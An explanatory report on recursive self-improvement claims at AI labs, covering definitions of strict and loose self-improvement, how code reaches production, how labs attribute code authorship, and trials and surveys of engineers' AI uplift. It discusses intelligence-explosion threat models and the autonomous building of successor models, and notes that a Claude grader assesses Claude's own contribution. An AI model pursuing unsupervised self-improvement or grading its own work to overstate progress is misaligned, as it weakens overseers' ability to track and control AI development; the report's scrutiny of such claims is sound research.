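# Recursive self-improvement claims in AI labs: what happens to engineering velocity when models write most of the code

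## What is being claimed, and how does code reach production?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that an AI system could design and build a more capable successor, which could then build a better one. It was mostly speculation for decades, but became a practical topic when AI companies began using their own models to write software, including the software that trains the next models. Dario Amodei runs one of these companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

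Whether model-written code brings self-improvement closer depends on what "self-improvement" means and on what happens to the code after the model writes it.

### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In the mid-1960s, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It could then build even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

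Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term RSI. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a 2008 post in which he described recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". The idea of a program rewriting itself describes today's labs poorly. A Claude model that edits training code changes software that will produce a different model, after a long and expensive computation, but leaves its own parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Each cycle of improvement therefore depends on an engineering organisation and a data centre, and their speed limits how fast it can go.

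In the strict sense, RSI means that AI systems do all of this without human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds that "We are not there yet" and that strict RSI is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 similarly defines RSI as the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. Press explanations tend to use similar definitions. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), for example, uses the phrase "without human guidance".

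The loose sense covers any use of AI that speeds up AI development. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI lab, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems, so scientists are still involved. Kavukcuoglu can therefore credit RSI with recent gains while Anthropic denies having reached it, without the two companies necessarily disagreeing about any fact.

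A more modest term, AI research automation, means handing over AI research and engineering tasks to AI systems, in part or in full. Strict RSI is the far end of that process. Definitions differ on whether automation must speed up progress. AISI describes a growing delegation of research work, which leaves open whether anybody goes faster as a result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI "that accelerates progress" in the field. This definition includes a speed-up, which is itself in dispute. The workshop showed how wide the dispute is, with some observers seeing the start of Good's feedback loop and others seeing something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier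 labs* keeps to delegation and proposes that labs publish how much of their research and development AI itself performs.

### From a task to running software

Code helps no one until it runs in production, the live system that customers or colleagues depend on. Most software organisations follow roughly the same steps to get a change there. Anthropic's example of a task for a junior employee, fixing an export button that has stopped working, is small enough to trace through every step.

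Someone first writes a description of the task. For a broken button, it says what users see when they press it and what should happen instead. A clear description helps avoid fixing the wrong problem. An engineer then takes on the task or passes it to a coding agent, a model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task over many steps.

The work starts on a branch. Teams keep their code under source control, usually with a program called Git, which stores past versions of every file. Everyone shares the main branch, and the team releases from it. A new branch is a separate line of work, where unfinished edits don't affect anyone else. Suppose the button fails because it sends dates in a format the server no longer accepts, and the fix takes three lines. A commit then saves the edit as a snapshot with an author, a time and a short message. Commits protect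 against lost work. They also let an engineer find, even months later, the change that introduced a fault and reverse only that change.

Next the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect line by line before it joins the main branch. In code review, a second person reads the proposal. The reviewer might know that the invoices page uses the same date function and still needs the old format, which the author had no reason to suspect. Review also catches code that works but that nobody else could maintain, and makes it harder for one person, or someone using a stolen account, to slip in something harmful. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

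Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Building turns the source files into a program that can run. Each test then gives some part of the program a known input and compares the result with the right answer. If the date fix breaks invoices, and a test covers invoices, CI fails and holds up the change. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before stops working or gets worse. CI catches only the regressions that somebody has written a test for.

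In a busy codebase, a colleague may rename the date function while the export fix is in review. The two changes touch different lines and each passes its tests alone, but the code crashes when both are merged. A merge queue prevents this by testing approved changes in order against the latest code, combined with any changes ahead of them in the queue, and merging those that pass.

Even then no customer has the fix. In a staged release, the team sends the new version to a small share of users or machines, perhaps one in a hundred, and widens the share gradually so that a bad change hurts few people. Monitoring tracks error rates, response times and other signs of health in the live system, and it picks up faults that appear only with real users and real data. If errors jump, the team rolls back to the previous version, which restores service before anyone has worked out the cause. But a rollback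 does not recover stored records that the faulty version has already overwritten.

Engineering velocity is the rate at which an organisation delivers working, useful changes, so it should be measured at the end of the route to production. Most published figures about AI-written code come from midway along that route, when code is merged, and some come from earlier.

### What is different inside an AI lab

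AI labs write interface and billing code, as other software companies do, but they also write code that produces models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the work involved. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations that measure how well a model performs, and build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale. They catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and they integrate successful ideas into a core training run. The company notes that a failure at any of these points can hold up the whole loop.

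Writing code is only part of AI research. Toner and colleagues distinguish the work of research engineers, who implement experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets, from that of research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. When their report came out in January 2026, most of AI's value appeared to come from engineering. In its June account, Anthropic is more optimistic about research, at least when someone has already specified the experiment, but still finds large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals.

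Some faults in training code are obvious. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single debugging flag.

Faults that raise no errors are harder to catch. A change to a data pipeline might accidentally drop one document in fifty, most of them long. The program would still finish and every test would pass, but the finished model would be slightly worse at long documents, and nobody would have a model trained on the full data to compare it with. Ordinary monitoring is little help because there is no error to count. Labs can try a change on small models first, though this uses experiment compute, the computing power a lab spends on testing research ideas. But some faults show only at full scale, and a small loss of quality is hard to distinguish from random variation between runs.

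Rollback also takes more computation here, because a team undoing a fault in the middle of training has to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters from earlier in the run) and repeat the training done since then. In evaluation code, a scoring script that wrongly rejects good answers can lead researchers to drop a useful idea or keep a bad one, and it distorts the results of every other change they test with it.

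### A ladder of five claims

Talk of acceleration in AI labs tends to slide between five claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Models write a share of the code. The usual measure is authorship share, the fraction of merged code that a lab attributes to a model; Anthropic put its own above 80% in May 2026.
2. People get more done. The measure is uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done in a given time, compared with having no AI.
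3. Organisations deliver working software faster. This is engineering velocity.
4. Models improve faster. The measure is progress speed-up, the factor by which a lab's rate of capability improvement exceeds its rate in an earlier baseline period.
5. That improvement feeds on itself, so that each better model hastens the next.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic with a similar chain, which runs from task delegation through faster progress to intelligence explosion and has a "not equal" sign at every link. Labs' own reports can blur these distinctions. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, lists lines of code changed and the company's capability index under the same heading, "Outputs". Lines changed relate to the bottom of the ladder, while the index, a single scale that combines many benchmark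 scores, relates to rung 4.

Models can write a large share of the code without making engineers more productive. An engineer who used to type a function in ten minutes may now spend ten minutes describing it, reading the agent's version and correcting it. Counting output can also mislead. Say an engineer with an agent builds in one day a dashboard that would have taken ten days by hand. That looks like a tenfold gain, but without the agent the engineer would probably have settled for a spreadsheet. The research group Epoch AI gives this warning about its own estimates of time saved. It says that without AI, engineers "would build less, or build differently", so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand overstates the gain. Anthropic acknowledges that its line counts almost certainly overstate the true rise in productivity.

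Faster individual work doesn't guarantee faster delivery, because each change still has to get through review, CI, the merge queue and release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that only part of the large gains on individual tasks carried through to software that was shipped and used. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

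A lab can also deliver software faster without improving its models faster, for instance by shipping chat app features every day while its research waits for chips. Conversely, a lab that doubles its computing power may improve its models faster with no help from AI. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026, but adds that the compute available to them had also grown substantially since 2025. Crediting AI therefore requires separating its contribution from those of other inputs. Anthropic's safety policy includes this requirement, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained earlier rate, and that AI, rather than compute or other inputs, be a plausible cause. The evaluation organisation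 METR has tried to test for both inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), found that progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even a real doubling of speed might happen only once, because a good tool can make a lab faster without leading to further gains. For improvement to compound, each gain has to bring the next one sooner, even as the easy ideas run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say whether this happens depends on the returns on software research, the need for more computing power and the time it takes to train new systems. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already passed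 its threshold, still treats compounding as conditional.

This top rung, compounding, is a claim about the pace of progress, so it is also distinct from strict RSI, which is about who does the work. AI systems might one day build their successors without human help, with each improvement smaller and slower than the last. Progress might also compound for years at a lab where people still choose every experiment, because their tools keep getting better.

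## How much of the labs' code do models write?

At Anthropic and Google, models now write most of the new code. But the labs count different things, and one lab's share of lines is hard to compare with another's share of pull requests. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Each figure therefore needs a date, a unit and a denominator (the total the lab divides by).

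### The published figures

Anthropic gives the most detail on authorship. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. The figure is a share of all lines merged to production, so it excludes scripts and experiments that never reach production.

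Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code. This estimate is easy to confuse with the measured share. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses the leaders' estimate.

In a footnote, Anthropic gives two reasons why it considers the measured share conservative. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code and other files that nobody wrote by hand. The remaining fifth was therefore not all written by people.

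Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same account, it gives the baseline as 2021–2025. These can't both be exact, because lines per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. The 2024 comparison is safer to use because Anthropic specifies the quarter and unit.

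The two Anthropic figures can be roughly checked against each other. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them written by people. The same engineer would now merge 800, with at least 640 from Claude and up to 160 from everything else. Engineers who have Claude write most of their code are unlikely to be writing 60% more by hand than before, so a good part of those 160 lines is probably generated files and Claude's own work that the attribution system missed, as the footnote suggests. With the leaders' figure of 90%, the remainder would be 80 lines. On either figure, Claude accounts for roughly nine-tenths or more of the growth since 2024.

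The value of this growth is harder to establish. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one obvious motive for padding. But when it surveyed research staff in March 2026, their median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, half the rise in lines.

Google's best-known figure covers the whole company, so it includes much software unrelated to training models. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time of the article, with human developers reviewing the results. *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated*, from the coding-tool vendor Roo Code, describes the earlier 50% as a share of code that reviewers accepted and Google did not roll back. If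 that is right, Google's measure is somewhat stricter than a count of merged lines, because it excludes changes that were merged and later rolled back.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, puts the AI-written share of production code at about 75%. A more informative figure is the share of pull requests at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, that autonomous agents generated, which was only 11.9%, up from 7.5% in April. A person steered or contributed to the other 88%. Google titles this part of its assessment "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

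OpenAI's September account focuses on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

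Runtime and spending measure inputs, so an agent that runs all night on a dead end adds more to the total than one that fixes a serious bug in ten minutes. Counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and produce, have the same problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, a reminder that token counts include plenty of text that isn't code.

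OpenAI does give an authorship share of 100% for one internal product. According to a summary of OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, a team spent five months building the product with no manually written code. Codex, the company's coding agent, produced about a million lines across 1,500 pull requests. The engineers still had plenty of work designing the agents' environment and building the feedback loops that kept the agents on course. The share of code written by models can't rise any further for this product, but the amount of human work behind each change could still fall a long way.

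### How a line gets its author

A finished line of code doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, so a lab has to infer authorship from records. The three common methods each produce different errors.

The simplest method relies on commit metadata, the information that Git stores with each saved change. A coding agent can add itself as a co-author, and a script can then count the commits or pull requests that carry its name. This takes little effort and works on public code too. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) used co-author labels to track a million open-source repositories, and found that the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying (2026), a research outfit that tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests at the start of December and found a public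 sign of an agent in 17.8%.

Those shares are far below the labs' own. Lower use of agents outside the labs probably explains part of the difference, but a missing label doesn't prove that a person wrote the code. A developer can switch the label off, or paste in code from a chatbot that isn't connected to Git. Labels can also overstate how much an agent wrote. If an engineer rewrites half of an agent's commit before saving it, the whole commit still carries the agent's name. Many teams also squash a branch's commits into one when they merge, which can remove the label or apply it to lines that other people wrote.

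Amplifying's totals also depend heavily on the unit counted. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the 225.8 million commits and pull requests that Amplifying attributes to agents on GitHub. But Amplifying counts Codex by pull requests and Replit Agent by the checkpoint commits it makes after each prompt. An agent that commits after every prompt might add twenty units to the total for work that another agent submits as one. Amplifying warns against reading the totals as a like-for-like ranking.

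Editor logs give finer detail. A code editor can record whether each insertion was typed, accepted from a suggestion or made by an agent, and the lab divides the model's characters by all characters inserted. But the logs record code as it is written, and much of that code never reaches the main branch. Text pasted from another window may also be counted as the engineer's own.

In line matching, the lab keeps a copy of everything its models produce and searches the merged code for the same lines. This handles mixed commits well, because it can credit eleven lines to the agent and four to the engineer. But a match can break when a formatter changes the spacing or an engineer renames a variable. Short lines cause false matches, since thousands of functions contain an identical closing bracket or `return None`.

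Even with a perfect record of who typed what, lines of code would be a flawed measure of work, partly because some code is more verbose. Suppose an agent and an engineer build equally useful features, but the agent writes three lines for every one the engineer writes. The agent would do half of the work and get credit for 75% of the lines. Outside the labs, AI seems to inflate lines of code more than other measures of output. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a finding by Demirer and colleagues that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on releases.

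Code that doesn't last causes a related error. If an agent merges 1,000 lines on Monday and replaces them with another 1,000 on Thursday, the count of merged lines is 2,000, though the codebase has grown by only 1,000. A lab could count only the lines that survive for, say, three months, but it would then have to wait that long for the figure. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) studies both what agents contribute to real-world projects and how the code changes over time.

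The most basic difficulty is that whoever types a change may not be the one who worked out what to change. An engineer might tell an agent to open a certain file, reject empty dates before line 40 and return a particular error message. The agent types the three lines, but the engineer has already made every decision in them. Conversely, an agent may spend an hour tracing a crash to one wrong setting, which the engineer then corrects by hand. Attribution software would credit the engineer with that fix.

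### One week's work, counted several ways

An invented example shows how far apart honest figures can be. Suppose a small team at a lab completes five tasks in a week.

| Task | Pull requests | Lines merged | Lines by the agent | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results dashboard | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Specified the layout, sent it back four times |
| Data loader rewrite | 2 | 600 | 380 | Took turns with the agent |
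| Fix for a crashing job | 1 | 20 | 20 | Passed on a one-line bug report, approved the fix |
| Changes to training settings | 5 | 80 | 0 | Did all of it |
| New scoring rule for a test | 1 | 300 | 0 | Did all of it |
| **Total** | **10** | **3,000** | **2,400** | |

The agent wrote 80% of the week's lines of code and contributed to four of the ten pull requests, or 40%. It finished one of five tasks (20%) without steering, and that task produced one of the ten pull requests (10%). The team could truthfully publish any of these four figures.

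DeepMind's two figures can both be true. An agent can write three-quarters of a lab's code but produce only about an eighth of its pull requests autonomously if people stay involved in most changes and the biggest changes contain most of the agent's lines.

Generated files can move the result even further. Suppose the dashboard also needs a 7,000-line file listing the exact version of every outside library it uses. The agent runs a standard tool that creates the file in a second. If the team counts those lines as the agent's, its share of the same week's work rises from 80% to 94%. If the team leaves them in the total but doesn't credit them to the agent, which is how Anthropic's footnote treats auto-generated code, the share falls to 24%.

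None of these percentages reflects how important the code is. The scoring rule is 300 lines written without the agent's help, but it may determine which research ideas the lab pursues for the next month.

### Typing the code and leading the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that covers AI research and development as a whole and tries to capture more than who types the code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work inside the company and that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly.

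Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it works at AL4 on Epoch AI's six-level automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that at AL4 a person supplies a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions.

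Anthropic gives the example of a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and a one-sentence instruction to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and deals with any new faults. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation, and the engineer judges the work.

The 26% is for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. By Anthropic's measure, it had not fully automated any part of its research three months after Claude's share of merged lines passed 80%.

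To build the index, Anthropic first collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level.

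This design makes 26% more relevant than 80% to RSI in the strict sense, because the denominator includes work that produces no code. It also relies on a good deal of judgement. A Claude model grades Claude's contribution, which is a reason for caution even if the grader is a separate copy. Work that leaves no written record, such as a decision two researchers reach over lunch, is likely to be missing from the sample, and it may well be the work that people lead most.

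The headline figure depends most on where graders draw the line between AL3 and AL4. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then at least 64% is at AL3. A slightly more generous grader could move enough of that work to AL4 to double the headline figure. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could likewise reflect many tasks crossing the line at about the same time, with a smaller change in how people work. As 吕 reports, Anthropic accepts that the boundary is partly subjective and that comparisons between labs would need a common method and outside verification. It plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, partly so that they can monitor measures like this one.

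Anthropic also reports that Claude Code had a 76% success rate in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The rate covers only work that staff chose to delegate, and people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so a high success rate is compatible with Claude leading only a quarter of the work overall.

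OpenAI has looked at the same issue by tracking human interventions. In the six months before its September account, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the company's November follow-up that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks with no human help. The two percentages don't show a trend, because the November tasks are shorter and the denominators differ (successful tasks in September, apparently all tasks in November). "No human help" also differs from Anthropic's "leads", since an engineer who steps in once to correct Claude might still leave it in charge of most of the job.

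Such an average also depends heavily on the mix of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A lab could raise its overall success rate by giving agents more training runs to check.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed sorting internal usage logs by research activity, and OpenAI uses its list of activities to break down agents' work by type. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. In January 2026, most of the agents' tokens went on research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. One internal team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

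High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is partly because tokens measure the amount of text, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people remain in charge of its research agenda, choose which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

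## How much faster do engineers work with AI?

Estimates of how fast engineers work with AI, relative to working without it, range from slightly below 1x, meaning AI slowed them down, to about 12x. The lowest comes from a randomised trial that used models from early 2025, and the highest from Anthropic staff's own estimates for the models they use now. Better tools explain part of the gap, and differences in what the studies measured and who took part explain the rest.

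### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which engineers get AI, or which tasks they may use it for. If engineers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it best, and a comparison with their other tasks would overstate how much it helps. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes an early trial at Google in which 96 engineers did the same assigned task. Those with AI features took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114.

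METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used people's real work instead. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The codebases averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards for new code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one task into three or padding the code.

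The engineers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, which took two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the work, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

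Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected more reliable models to do better.

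The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because it concerns people and not models. They had done the work themselves and were wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

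But by then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and one compared working by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

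Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the total is 18 hours either way and the trial shows no effect.

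One developer also finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

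METR has suggested several fixes, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with better pay would reduce refusals but cost more. Set tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from selecting tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Older research can't make up for these problems. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools only 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised, all published between 2022 and 2025.

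### Natural comparisons from 2026

The best evidence on newer agents comes from quasi-experiments, in which researchers study a change that reached some people and not others. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. They selected active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January, then predicted how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used them.

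The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. When the researchers tested the method with a false rollout date of October 2025, it gave an effect close to zero, as it should.

The study also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. This is weaker evidence because engineers may use agents most in weeks full of small, easy changes.

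The 24% probably understates uplift as defined here, because Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors and the study measures only what the new agents added. But the number of pull requests can also rise because engineers split the same work into smaller ones. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

A second study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), used a temporary loss of access to Claude Fable 5 as a natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects. Most of them switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a common coding benchmark. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used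 Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the share had little room to rise, because Fable 5 users had already merged about 93% of their pull requests before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, so a merge rarely meant that anyone else had judged the work.

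Hua's more informative test covers ordinary model upgrades. Developers who moved to a new model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This is evidence against each new release causing a large, immediate increase in the number of changes developers merge. Everyone in the study had an agent, so the test can't show whether having one helps. It also can't detect a gain if developers use the better model to attempt harder changes but submit the same number of them.

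### What people report

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 comes from a poll of 130 people. They compared how much they produced using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, to how much they would have produced without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, a sensible attempt to exclude work that people took on only because AI reduced the effort involved.

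Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties or their own biases. METR has also shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. The poll was much larger than the surveys Anthropic reported for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had found an earlier survey to be weak evidence, partly because of the survey's size and framing.

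A fourfold uplift is a stronger claim than poll respondents may realize. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if every technical employee could work four hours for every hour that passed. An engineer could answer "4x" without believing this, because they finished yesterday's script in a quarter of the usual time.

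By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Cotra says a tenfold uplift would be like researchers living through ten days for every day outside, with their thinking and reading sped up as much as their typing. Cotra had separately estimated that Anthropic would need an uplift of roughly ten to explain how fast its models were improving, but calls that figure very uncertain. The staff reports are weak evidence on their own because no survey question or sample size has been published.

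Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Even those answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

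The results are easier to compare as uplift factors. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, for example, the factor is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84.

| Source | Period | People | Measure | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Feb–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | 0.84 |
| METR, second trial | From Aug 2025 | 47 new developers | Same | 1.04 |
| METR, second trial | From Aug 2025 | 10 returning developers | Same | 1.22 |
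| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Jan–Apr 2026 | Microsoft engineers | Merged pull requests, compared with older AI tools | 1.24 |
| METR, survey | Feb–Apr 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate of value | 1.4–2 |
| METR, survey | Feb–Apr 2026 | Same | Own estimate of speed | 3 |
| Anthropic, poll | Mar 2026 | 130 research staff | Own estimate of output | 4 |
| Cotra | By Nov 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informal reports | 12 |

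### Time saved and value gained

The models improved a great deal between the first and last rows of the table. The choice of measure clearly also matters, because the survey's two rows come from the same people in the same months, and one figure is at least 50% larger than the other. The field has no standard measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different markers of productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, and a single study typically uses five.

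In a note, METR (2026) explains why even perfect measurements would differ. In one example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer needs both, so METR sets the value of a day at the square root of the product of the two counts. The engineer then does best by spending half the day on each, which yields four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

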